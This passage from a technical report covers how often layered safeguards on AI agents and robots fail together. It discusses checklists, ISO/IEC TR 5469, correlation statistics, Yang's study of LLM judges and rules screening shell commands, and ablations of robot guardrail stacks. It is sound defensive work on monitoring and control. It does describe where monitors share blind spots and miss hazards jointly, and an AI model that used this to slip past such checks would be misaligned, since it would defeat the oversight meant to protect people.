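No failure data supports the new weights. Shorthill and colleagues cite the lack of such data as a reason for their method, and Bao and colleagues call the reweighting "a preliminary solution". The old upper limit at least corresponded to dependent-failure values in the literature.

The results also depend heavily on individual grades. Changing the separation grade from A+ to A accounts for the whole difference between 0.429 and 0.568. The two software values add up to 0.997, so only 0.3% of software failures count as independent. If the assessors had graded "analysis" B instead of D for both groups, the sum would have exceeded 1, implying more shared failures than total failures. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and list ways to rescale the values.

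A total near 1 is reasonable for identical programs, because they make the same mistake on the same input. It doesn't show that the table can rank programs that differ in part, which a robot developer needs. Suppose an assessor applies the software table to the kitchen robot. They give separation the worst grade because both safeguards use one camera, diversity and understanding a B, and everything else a C. The resulting β is 0.31, close to the 0.29 from the counts. If the assessor gives separation a B as well, β falls to 0.11. Because the assessor's choice of one grade can change β this much, agreement with the measured value is no evidence that the weights are right.

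### A checklist for learned safeguards

The checklist below combines the shared causes in earlier sections, the nuclear study and the diversity measures in TR 5469. It is not a standard, and no data exists to calibrate it. An assessor should go through it once for every pair of safeguards.

| What the safeguards may share | Joint failure it would cause | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and sensor stream | In dim light, both take drain cleaner for cooking oil | Darken or blur the image during a staged hazard |
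| Base model and visual encoder (the part that turns images into numbers) | Neither connects a sealed can on a burner with an explosion | Replace one safeguard's base model and recount joint misses on the same demands |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Neither reacts to a gas canister, because no training scene contained one | Stage kinds of hazard that are missing from both data sets |
| Hazard list and policy text | Both allow an action that the list omits | Take hazards from accident records instead of the list |
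| Context shown to the checker | Both accept the planner's description of a knife as a "utensil" | Correct the description and see whether the verdicts change |
| Source of labels | The model that labelled the training scenes marked hot pan handles as harmless, and both safeguards learned this | Have people relabel a sample, then count misses on similar hazards |
| Computer, network and model provider | An outage silences both, and the robot carries on | Cut the connection during a hazard and check that the robot stops |
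| Timing | Both wait for one slow processor and act after the pan has tipped over | Overload the processor and record when the robot reaches a safe state |
| Development team | Both designs treat a motionless arm as safe, even with a hot pan above a child | Ask outsiders who have not seen the designs to stage hazards |
| Test set | Developers adjusted both until they passed the same scenes, and both fail elsewhere | Compare joint miss rates on the old scenes and on new ones |

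An item scores 0 if the safeguards have nothing in common there, 1 if they overlap in part, and 2 if they share it or nobody knows. The last rule matters because model vendors often don't disclose their training data. Suppose the kitchen robot's developers answer as follows:

| Item | Kitchen robot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and sensor stream | One camera supplies the monitor and the vision software that names objects for the planner | 2 |
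| Base model and visual encoder | Models from two companies, each trained partly on the same public web pages | 1 |
| Training and fine-tuning data | The same 5,000 simulated kitchen scenes | 2 |
| Hazard list and policy text | One list for both | 2 |
| Context shown to the checker | The checker reads the planner's text, and the monitor receives only images | 0 |
| Source of labels | One language model labelled the scenes for both | 2 |
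| Computer, network and model provider | The checker runs on a remote server and the monitor on the robot | 0 |
| Timing | The checker acts before the robot moves, and the monitor acts during the movement | 0 |
| Development team | One team built both | 2 |
| Test set | The team set both alarm thresholds on the same scenes | 2 |
| Total | | 13 of 20 |

The total of 13 does not convert into a β. Shorthill and colleagues show that if a checklist multiplies its items, one strong defence can hide many weak ones. If 18 defences score 0.99, where 1 means no defence, and one scores 0.1, β comes out at 0.083, although the system has almost no protection. Adding items has the opposite weakness. If two safeguards share only a camera, nine items score zero and keep the total low, although the shared camera can make both safeguards fail on every demand it can't see.

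The scores are more useful for deciding what to test. The kitchen team could rerun its 30 joint misses, changing one shared item at a time. Suppose at least one safeguard catches 16 of them with better lighting, and a corrected hazard list leads to 7 more catches. Seven joint misses remain, of which chance would produce about 4. Dividing by 89.4 as before, the camera contributes about 0.18 to β, the hazard list 0.08 and unknown causes 0.03. These add up to 0.29, and each part now comes from a count rather than a grade. Some misses may be fixed by either change, and the split then depends on which change the team tries first.

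### International guidance on AI redundancy

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), offers guidance but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It also classifies AI by its role. A learned safeguard that decides on its own to stop a robot would fall under usage level A1, which covers automated decisions within a safety system. Level C includes AI that clearly adds protection but whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A developer who places a learned monitor at level C should therefore not rely on its miss rate to reach the required level of safety.

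The Indian edition of TR 5469 lists three architectures: a conventional back-up for the learned component, a supervisor that keeps the component within safe limits, and redundant learned components whose outputs go to a voter. According to a note, one of the three is sufficient. The draft gave redundancy a smaller role. The slides *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presented it as the option for cases where neither a back-up nor safe limits exist.

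According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, redundancy works better with diversity, which reduces the likelihood of systematic failures. It names eight sources of diversity:

- development teams
- labelling rules
- ways of formulating the problem
- training data
- hardware
- sensing
- methods of self-checking
- the AI technology itself

Most of these correspond to items in the checklist above. The hazard list, the context and the test set do not appear among them.

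TR 5469 describes N-version programming for neural networks as training several models independently, so that they are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why independent training does not guarantee this. TR 5469 also allows developers to argue that redundant networks are free of common-cause failure, and recommends demonstrating this through verification, validation and simulation. Simulation can reveal joint misses, but a finite number of runs without one only puts an upper bound on how common they are likely to be.

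A third recommendation is to include rare but serious events in tests more often than they occur in use. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it distorts β, as would happen in the kitchen test if half the demands took place in dim light. Testers who follow it have to reweight the results to match the real mix of conditions before they report a joint miss rate.

None of this establishes how much credit a developer can claim for a diverse pair. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, proposed using three or more redundant learned components that differ either in their inputs and functions, or in their models, training data and teams. They suggested that wrong outputs from such a group might count as a "safe fault" under ISO 26262 if the components work independently. But apart from a rule in ISO 26262 for dividing a safety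 requirement between components, they knew of no method for lowering each component's required safety level. Every component might therefore need the measures for the original level, in which case redundancy would not save development work.

Requirements are due in a technical specification, TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, as a new project in May 2024, and DIN, the German standards body, still lists it as a project in *Artificial intelligence*. Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI systems, and AI as a development tool, and is for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will contain examples, is listed as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says the series will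 include details on machine learning. These descriptions mention architectures and methods, but no numerical method for common-cause failure. Until TS 22440 is published, developers have only the guidance in TR 5469.

### When a checklist is worth using

A team can use a checklist before any safeguard exists to decide whether to buy a second camera or write a second hazard list, while either is still inexpensive. Bao and colleagues similarly recommend their method for comparing designs early and finding where diversity is worth the expense.

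Checklists also help to explain joint misses. The count of 30 in the kitchen test doesn't show what the safeguards had in common on those demands, which a developer needs to know to reduce the number. A checklist can also reveal problems that don't show up in the count. If the test writers used the same hazard list as the safeguards, and the list omits pressurised cans, the tests will contain no cans and the joint miss rate will look low. The checklist would flag both the list and the test set.

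The main argument against checklists is that nobody has established how much each item matters for learned components. The hardware weights also came from expert judgement, but those experts had decades of experience with valves, relays and sensors. The nuclear study had no failure records to support its software weights, and no comparable record exists for robot safeguards. A developer can improve the score without making the robot safer, for example by switching to another vendor's model that has the same blind spots. The checklist also leaves out shared difficulty.

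Calibration would require scoring many pairs of safeguards, running each pair on the same hazards, and checking whether the scores predict the joint misses. Yang's results suggest that a difference in mechanism would get a large weight, but they include only one pair with different mechanisms. Until someone collects such data, a score can justify a test or a design change, but not a value for β.

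## Measuring correlated errors on a shared set of hazards

A team with two working safeguards can replace the checklist with a measurement by running both on the same hazardous demands, recording which ones each misses, and counting those that both miss.

### Recording misses case by case

For the kitchen robot, the test has six steps:

1. Fix the demands and their labels before testing, and store the scene, the lighting and the kind of hazard with each one.
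2. Run every demand in simulation with both safeguards recording verdicts but unable to act.
3. Remove the scenes in which the robot did no harm.
4. Save each raw verdict with the time and the exact version of the model that gave it. Apply the definition of a miss afterwards, so that a change of definition doesn't require a new test.
5. Run each safeguard again on a sample of the demands to see how often it disagrees with itself.
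6. Fill in the two-by-two table for every pair of safeguards, and count the demands that the whole stack misses.

Harmless scenes left in the set can make unrelated safeguards look correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored seven chatbot defences on the same 800 prompts, and two had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Both passed on the undefended chatbot's answers, so both were counted as failing on exactly the prompts where those answers were harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the system with no defence as a control, which the second and third steps do for the robot.

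The repeat runs matter because learned safeguards don't always give the same result on the same case. Yang had three language-model judges reassess about 100 cases each, one at a time instead of in batches of ten, and up to 12% of the miss labels changed. Such random changes usually make two safeguards look less correlated than they are, because a safeguard whose results vary between runs can't consistently match another's.

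### Four statistics from one table

In the kitchen test, the plan checker's miss rate *p*_A is 0.10, the scene monitor's miss rate *p*_B is 0.08, and the joint miss rate *p*_AB is 0.03. The table below gives four measures of the overlap. The last two columns show what each statistic would be if the safeguards failed independently, and if the checker missed everything the monitor missed.

| Statistic | Formula | Kitchen robot | Independent | Complete overlap |
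|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed over predicted joint misses | *p*_AB / (*p*_A *p*_B) | 3.75 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that B misses, given that A missed | *p*_AB / *p*_A | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| φ | (*p*_AB − *p*_A *p*_B) / √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | ln *p*_AB / ln √(*p*_A *p*_B) | 1.45 | 2 | 1.05 |

**The ratio** measures how wrong the multiplication argument was. It is a poor way to compare pairs of safeguards because its maximum depends on their solo miss rates. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of demands could reach a ratio of 100. Leaving harmless scenes in the set also raises the ratio. Adding 1,000 of them to the kitchen test would halve all three rates and double the ratio to 7.5.

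The conditional miss rate would stay at 0.30 in that case, because it counts only the demands that the checker missed. The rate depends on which safeguard's misses are counted, and it rises to 0.375 for the checker on the demands that the monitor missed.

**φ** is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two columns of ones and zeros. It can reach 1 only if both safeguards have the same miss rate. Otherwise, with *p*₁ the smaller rate and *p*₂ the larger, its maximum is

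φ_max = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)))

For the kitchen robot, the maximum φ is √(0.08 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.92)), or 0.88. Dividing φ by this maximum gives 0.31, which is the fraction of the possible excess in shared misses that occurred. The safeguards share 22 more misses than independence predicts and could share at most 72 more.

Rearranging the formula for φ gives the joint miss rate from the solo rates:

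*p*_AB = *p*_A *p*_B + φ√(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) *p*_B(1 − *p*_B))

Even a small φ can greatly raise the joint miss rate of good safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 1% of demands and φ is 0.1, the joint miss rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang's own measure, **multiplication-equivalent layers**, is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each one failed at the geometric mean of the solo rates. The kitchen robot's two safeguards are equivalent to 1.45 such layers. The lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor, is ln(0.08) / ln √(0.10 × 0.08), or 1.05. The floor is above 1 because the monitor alone is slightly better than the average of the two. Yang therefore also reports the percentage of the distance from its floor to independence that a stack covers. For the kitchen robot, this is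 (1.45 − 1.05) / (2 − 1.05), or about 43%.

The measure extends directly to stacks of more than two layers, whereas φ and the conditional rate describe pairs. It does not measure how well the layers perform, because the formula divides out their average miss rate.

### How precise a count of 30 is

Yang uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for joint misses, which is computed from the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it. For 30 joint misses in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 2.03% to 4.26%. At the lower end, 30 or more joint misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, 30 or fewer would. If the safeguards failed independently, the expected rate would be 0.8%, well below the interval. If the solo rates are treated as known, the ratio of observed to predicted misses is between about 2.5 and 5.3, and the number of equivalent layers is between 1.31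 and 1.61.

The conditional miss rate is estimated from the same 30 joint misses, so its relative uncertainty is about the same. For 30 of 100, the interval is 21% to 40%.

These intervals assume 1,000 separate demands. If the team had instead staged 100 scenes ten times each, with the same result on every repeat of a scene, the evidence would amount to 3 joint misses in 100. The interval would then run from 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes the rate predicted under independence. A team with partly repeated scenes can use a bootstrap, drawing a sample of whole scenes at random with replacement, recomputing the statistic, and repeating this thousands of times.

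φ is especially unstable when misses are rare. In one control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against an undefended chatbot and correlated the runs. Against a chatbot that gave in on about 15 of 100 harmful requests, the three correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. With only the first two runs, the study would have reached a conclusion that the third run overturned. A few cases that change from one run to the next can move φ by more than the difference between two candidate safeguards.

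### Yang's study of software safeguards

The most detailed published measurement of this kind concerns computer-using AI agents, not robots. Yang (October 2026) tested safeguards on 1,119 written-out actions, such as shell commands, which people or models had labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". The 560 "block" actions serve as the hazardous demands.

The actions came from three collections. The first was the benchmark that developers had used to tune the rules. Developers on the same project wrote the second after freezing the rules, but then added rules for some of the cases that got through. The third covered cloud systems and similar areas that the default rules did not target.

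The safeguards were 174 hand-written text patterns and four language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often revealed the answer. On the third collection, showing the description to a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, eliminated all its misses. A robot test could reveal the answer in the same way if the plan checker reads a scene file that names the hazard.

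The results below count an action that a judge sent for human review as a miss:

| | Two judges (6 pairs) | Rules and one judge (4 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Median φ | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Median φ as a share of its maximum | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Pairs with a statistically significant correlation | 6 | 0 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Floor | 1.02 to 1.17 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

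Adding judges helped only slowly, and all four together were worth 1.65 layers. Changing the vendor didn't help much either. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with an Anthropic judge gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, inside or close to the range for pairs of Anthropic judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for language models in general, across 2,485 pairs of models tested on one set of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and sharing a developer raised this by only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

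Yang measured what each layer adds by counting the "block" actions that three judges miss and the new layer catches, summed over the four possible sets of three judges. The rules added 86 and a fourth judge added 22. Yang then gave the rules an extra pack of patterns for cloud systems, which cut their miss rate when used alone from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the rules still added only 86. All four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught in the third collection.

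The pack also made the correlation look worse. The rules' solo misses fell while the joint misses stayed the same, so φ rose and the number of equivalent layers dropped. Likewise, if the kitchen robot's developers fixed the checker on 40 of the 70 demands that only it misses, φ would rise from 0.27 to 0.39 and the conditional miss rate from 0.30 to 0.50, although the joint miss rate would still be 3%. As with β, a correlation statistic should therefore always be reported with the joint miss rate.

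A layer as weak as the rules in the third collection, which missed 52.9% of the "block" actions, can fail independently of its partner and still let through about half of what the partner misses. Pairing the rules with a judge beat pairing two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the second collection, but in only one on the third.

Yang also tested the safeguards on 558 risky shell scripts from another research team, and every safeguard missed most of them. Pairs combining the rules with a judge came 43% to 49% of the way from their floor to independence, compared with 86% to 110% in the main study. Pairs of judges came 11% to 19% of the way. The pairs with rules were still closer to independence than the pairs of judges, but they were no longer nearly independent on these harder scripts.

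### Results that depend on scoring and on the model version

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 "block" actions to a human reviewer, and no other safeguard sent more than 17. These are the five of Yang's conclusions that reversed when referrals counted as misses instead of catches:

| Quantity | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's solo miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
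| φ between GPT-5.5 and each other judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Cases that GPT-5.5 added to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Each time, counting referrals as catches flattered the judge that referred the most cases.

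The second problem was that one judge changed during the test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, Yang could detect the substitution only from the model name logged with each call. It affected 79% of the "block" actions in the third collection and 32% in the first. Yang had decided beforehand to analyse only the version that answered most batches, but this would have left 279 of the 560 actions. Yang therefore dropped the rule, reported the full set and checked each version separately.

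Yang then repeated the test with fixed model versions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5 in the main test and 38 in an older run that the operator had recorded as Sonnet 4.6. Solo miss rates varied by a factor of two to four with the version and testing conditions. The pattern across pairs barely changed. Two judges were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules plus a judge were equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18.

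A robot whose plan checker runs on a remote server has the same problem. If the provider changes the model during a test, the joint miss rate combines results from two stacks, and the robot may be running neither of them next month. Testers can detect such a change by logging the model version with every verdict.

### Stratifying by difficulty

A high φ can come from a shared component or from some demands being hard for any safeguard. *Stratifying* means dividing the demands into groups of similar difficulty and checking whether the safeguards still fail together within each group.

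Lighting can serve as the grouping for the kitchen robot, using the counts from the previous section:

| Lighting | Demands | Checker misses | Monitor misses | Joint misses if independent within the group | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 100 | 40 | 35 | 14 | 22 |
| Good | 900 | 60 | 45 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 17 | 30 |

If the hazards are not grouped by lighting, independence predicts 8 joint misses, which is 22 fewer than observed. Grouping them by lighting raises the prediction to 17, which explains 9 of the 22 excess misses, or 41%. The other 13 come from something else, which could include differences in difficulty within each group.

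The *odds ratio* is another way to make this comparison. It divides the odds that the monitor misses when the checker misses by the odds that the monitor misses when the checker acts. A value of 1 means the misses are independent. For all 1,000 demands, the odds ratio is (30 × 850) / (70 × 50), or 7.3. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the odds ratios of the separate groups into one, which here is 3.9.

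Grouping the data can also reveal a correlation that doesn't show up in the total. In Yang's pooled data, with referrals counted as catches, the odds ratios for the rules with each judge were 2.19, 1.19, 0.86 and 0.72, so two pairs appeared to fail together less often than chance. When the comparison was made within each of the three collections and the results were combined, all four odds ratios were above 1, from 1.74 to 3.96. The pooled figures are lower because the rules did worst on the third collection, where the judges missed few cases. None of the four combined ratios was statistically significant, but they are a reason to doubt that the rules and judges failed as independently as a median φ near zero suggests.

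**A difficulty score.** Lighting is easy to record, but most of what makes a case hard has no label. Yang instead scored each action by the share of other safeguards that missed it. For any pair of judges, the score left out both members, because a score that included them would partly repeat the outcome it was meant to explain. Yang then calculated how much of the excess joint failure difficulty accounts for. The answer depended on which safeguards supplied the score:

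| Safeguards that supply the difficulty score | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Including the rules lowers the share because their misses carry little information about which actions are hard for a language model, so they make the score noisier. The share also depends on how a miss is defined, because the definition determines which joint failures need explaining. With only two judges, the score has three possible values (neither, one or both missed), too few to group the actions well.

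Even with a better score, the method could count a shared blind spot as difficulty. If all four judges had learned the same blind spot from similar training data, the other two would miss those actions as well. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share explained by difficulty, and that the unexplained remainder doesn't prove a shared mechanism. Yang also tested one specific mechanism, that disguised commands might fool two judges at once. Disguised commands fooled two judges less often than plain ones did, although the test for the narrower kind of disguise rested on at most three joint misses.

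Alotaibi and Ahmed used a statistical model instead of groups. It estimates each safeguard's strength and each harmful request's difficulty from repeated attacks, then predicts how correlated the safeguards would be if difficulty were all they had in common. For 15 pairs of defences, the model predicted a φ of 0.49 and the observed value was 0.59, so difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. A second method, which adjusted for how often the undefended chatbot complied with each request, put the share at 71%. On a chatbot that refused more readily, the second method gave 34%. These attacks targeted each defence separately, so the shares describe common weaknesses rather than misses on the same input.

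Uncertainty about the difficulty share affects the choice of remedy but not the 3% joint miss rate, which is counted directly. A second camera should help if most of the excess comes from the camera, but demands that are hard for any vision model require a different kind of safeguard.

### Why finding no correlation does not show independence

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for a two-by-two table, gives the probability of an overlap at least as extreme as the one observed if the safeguards failed independently. A small probability is evidence of correlation, but a large one may only mean that too few hazards were tested.

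Suppose the kitchen team had staged 100 demands, and the checker missed 10, the monitor missed 8, and both missed 2. Fisher's test gives a probability of 0.18, which is not significant. But 2 joint misses is two and a half times the 0.8 expected under independence, and the exact interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.2% to 7%. A report that "found no significant correlation" would be accurate but would give the reader very little information about how often the two safeguards fail together.

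To support a claim of independence, testers need an *equivalence test*. They set a tolerable range of dependence in advance, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Yang chose odds ratios from 0.5 to 2. For the kitchen robot, an odds ratio of 2 would mean about 14 joint misses instead of 8, so safeguards could pass the test and still miss hazards together 70% more often than if they were independent.

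None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed. Their 90% intervals, with referrals counted as catches, were:

| Rules paired with | Interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

The first three pairs had too little data to pass the test even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. The Sonnet pair had enough data but failed at the lower end, because the rules and the judge might overlap less than independence predicts. With referrals counted as misses, this pair passed before Yang corrected for running four tests, but not after.

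A developer could reasonably test only the upper limit, because an unusually small overlap is good for safety. The Opus and Sonnet pairs would have met that limit. However, the developer would have to choose this test before seeing the data, and it would not fix the problem with the pooled odds ratios, which were lower than those within the collections.

Yang had also set a looser test, requiring φ to be below 0.30, and all four pairs passed it. As a planned check, Yang ran the same test on pairs of judges, and one clearly correlated pair, with an odds ratio of about 8.5, also passed. Passing the test therefore could not establish independence, so Yang discarded it. Yang concluded that the study had detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but had not established independence.

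Better evidence requires many more demands than teams usually stage. By the usual approximation, two safeguards with the kitchen robot's miss rates would need about 2,700 demands for an 80% chance of passing Yang's main test, even if they were independent. The number rises quickly as miss rates fall, because it depends mainly on the expected number of joint misses. A test with no joint misses gives only an upper limit on the joint miss rate.

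### What exists for robots

No published study of robot safeguards appears to give case-by-case misses for two or more safeguards on the same hazards. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) comes close in its design, testing several guardrails on robot-like agents. It finds that each one substantially lowers the rate of successful attacks, and ranks them by defence, usefulness and speed. A developer can't use these separate scores alone to choose which two guardrails to combine, because the second-best might miss the same attacks as the best. A weaker guardrail that catches some of those attacks would then add more.

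Some monitors combine checks designed to catch different failures. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents Sentinel, which monitors a learned robot policy with a statistical check for erratic movement and a vision-language model that detects when the robot moves smoothly without making progress on its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which covers the same system, notes that there may be other kinds of failure. Both checks could miss these, and only a count of joint misses would show how often that happens.

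The nearest measurement on robots is in *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which tested 13 vision-language models on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts at tasks such as stacking and assembly. The models judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. For each pair of models, the paper divides the number of attempts both misjudged by the number at least one misjudged. This ratio averaged 0.28 over all 78 pairs.

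The same statistic for the kitchen robot is 30 / 150, or 0.20, compared with 0.05 if the safeguards were independent. The value expected under independence rises with the error rate, so 0.28 is not necessarily high. The two best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, were each wrong on roughly a quarter of the attempts and had an overlap of 0.27, so both were wrong on about 11% of attempts, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone.

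These figures do not transfer to safeguards, because the models judged finished attempts and their errors include false alarms. In *FailBench*, the two models with the highest overlap, 0.82, answered "failure" almost regardless of the input, and nearly all their shared errors were successful attempts that they had labeled failures. As safeguards, they would have almost no joint misses but would stop nearly every task.

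## Experiments that remove or disturb one layer at a time

Testers can measure how often two safeguards miss the same hazards by comparing their recorded verdicts. To learn which shared part caused the joint misses, or how the stack behaves when one safeguard's response changes the other's input, they have to change the stack and run it again. In a *layer ablation*, they switch off a safeguard and measure how much harm increases. In *fault injection*, they damage something the stack depends on, such as the camera image, and record which safeguards fail.

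### Which configurations to run

A full ablation has four kinds of run, all on the same starting scenes: no safeguards, each safeguard alone, all but one, and the whole stack. For the kitchen robot's two safeguards, "each alone" and "all but one" are the same runs, so four runs are enough:

| Safeguards switched on | Harmful episodes | What the run estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | The number of hazardous demands |
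| Plan checker | 100 | The checker's solo miss rate, 10% |
| Scene monitor | 80 | The monitor's solo miss rate, 8% |
| Both | 30 | The joint miss rate, 3% |

Comparing rows shows that adding the monitor to the checker prevents 70 harmful episodes, which are the hazards that only the monitor catches. This interpretation holds only if each safeguard is a pure veto, meaning it either stops an action or lets it through unchanged.

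The four kinds of run cover all eight possible combinations of three layers, but only 10 of the 16 combinations of four. Testers can work out the remaining combinations from the logs of one run in which every safeguard records its verdict without acting, because those logs give the result of any combination of vetoes. If the logs and a real run disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one safeguard is doing something other than vetoing.

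Many ablation tables report only the whole stack and the runs with one layer removed. Those runs can't give the joint miss rate, because they don't include the number of hazards. Suppose a report on the kitchen robot gave 30 harmful episodes with both safeguards, 80 without the checker and 100 without the monitor, but left out the unprotected robot. At least 150 hazards must have existed, since that many got past one safeguard or the other. Any larger number fits too:

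| Harmful episodes with no safeguards | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.8% |
| 267 | 11% | 11% |
| 150 | 20% | 36% |

The same report is therefore consistent with safeguards that miss together far more often than chance, exactly as often, or less often.

Removing one layer at a time also hides the contribution of redundant layers. If the robot ran two identical copies of its checker, removing either copy would change nothing, and a reader might conclude that neither was useful.

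Testing each safeguard alone doesn't show how often they fail together. *RoboSafe* (2025) compares five guardrails for household robot agents on the same unsafe instructions. With one type of planner, the agent carried out 84% of the hazardous plans without a guardrail, 7% with a guardrail called ThinkSafe and 4% with RoboSafe. If both guardrails work as vetoes, the pair could let through anything from 0% to 4%. RoboSafe has two parts, one that reviews recent actions and one that assesses the next action. Its ablations change the underlying model and a weighting parameter but never switch off either part, so they don't show what each part adds.

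### The CT-SAFR ablation

*CT-SAFR* reports nearly all the runs a full ablation needs. A small language model, Mistral-7B, produces step-by-step reasoning and an action for a robot in a simulated warehouse. Layer 1 checks the reasoning for logical faults, and layer 2 checks the action against hand-written physical limits. Layer 3 samples five lines of reasoning and takes the majority's action. Layer 4 displays the result to a human operator. Removing layer 4 did not change the unsafe rate, so the table below omits it. The last column multiplies the layers' solo miss rates together, treating the 18.3% unsafe rate with no checks as the rate of hazardous demands.

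| Layers switched on | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | – |
| 1 | 14.5% | – |
| 2 | 9.3% | – |
| 3 | 11.2% | – |
| 1 and 2 | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 1 and 3 | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.4% | 4.5% |

Layers 1 and 2 together let through more unsafe outputs (12.7%) than layer 2 alone (9.3%). Adding a layer that can only veto outputs can't cause this increase, because anything that gets past both layers must also get past layer 2. Two of the pairs come very close to the independent prediction, but this inconsistency in the table makes it hard to take that as evidence that the layers fail independently.

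The other rows have the same problem. The outputs that get past layer 1 include everything that gets past layers 1 and 2 and everything that gets past layers 1 and 3. After subtracting the 2.4% that appears in both groups, at least 19.5% of outputs must get past layer 1, which is more than the 18.3% that were unsafe with no checks.

Adding up the losses is a quick check on any ablation table of this kind. Each loss counts the hazards that only the removed layer catches, so no hazard is counted twice and the total can't exceed what the whole stack prevents. In *CT-SAFR* the losses are 3.4, 6.8 and 10.3 points, which add up to 20.5, more than the 15.9 points the stack prevents.

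One possible explanation for the 3.4-point gap between the two rows is that the layers respond differently to a fault. When layer 1 rejects a line of reasoning, the system asks the model for a new one, whereas the robot halts when layer 2 rejects an action. If a plan contains both a logical fault and a path too close to a worker, layer 2 alone stops the robot. With layer 1 in front, the model writes a new plan, which may be unsafe in a way that the physical limits don't cover. The gap is almost as large as the 3.8 points that layer 1 removes by itself, so regeneration could explain all of it only if layer 1 rejects many more plans than that net figure implies, or if the new plans are usually unsafe.

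Layer 3 can also change the action, not just veto it. In the published procedure, layer 2 checks the action from the first line of reasoning. Layer 3 then returns the majority's action, which may be different and does not go back through layer 2. The majority vote could correct some unsafe plans, which might be why the full stack does better than independence predicts. It could also replace an action that passed the physical-limit check with one that would fail it.

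Chance may also contribute. The test suite had 500 scenarios and three runs, but the ablation table doesn't give the number of cases behind each row. If each row had 500 separate cases, the gap between 9.3% and 12.7% would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,500 cases, it would be about three standard errors. The table may also contain a mistake, since other figures in the paper conflict. The paper attributes 15% of the unsafe issues detected to layer 4, although removing that layer changed nothing. It also reports a combined detection rate of 96.4%, which would leave about 0.7% of outputs unsafe instead of 2.4%.

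Rerunning layers 1 and 2 with layer 1 set to halt would show whether regeneration is responsible. Logging all the verdicts on the original plans would show how much the layers' misses overlap. Until someone does this, the two pairs that look independent are poor evidence that layers miss independently.

### The LabGuard ablation

*LabGuard* runs each module alone but never removes one from the full set. Each configuration ran for 30 simulated episodes of the pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The unprotected robot averaged 2.8 violations per episode. An action filter, which limits the arm's position and speed, reduced the average to 0.9 by itself. The planning and semantic modules each reduced it to between 1.5 and 2.1, a risk score reduced it to 2.5, and all four together reduced it to 0.6.

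Treating these as miss rates and multiplying them predicts 0.3 violations per episode, half the number observed with the full set. The comparison is rough because one episode can contain several violations, and the full set's episodes were about an eighth longer than the unprotected robot's, leaving more time for violations. Even so, the three other modules together removed only 0.3 of the 0.9 violations per episode that the action filter left. Runs that each leave out one module would show whether all three contribute to that reduction or one accounts for all of it.

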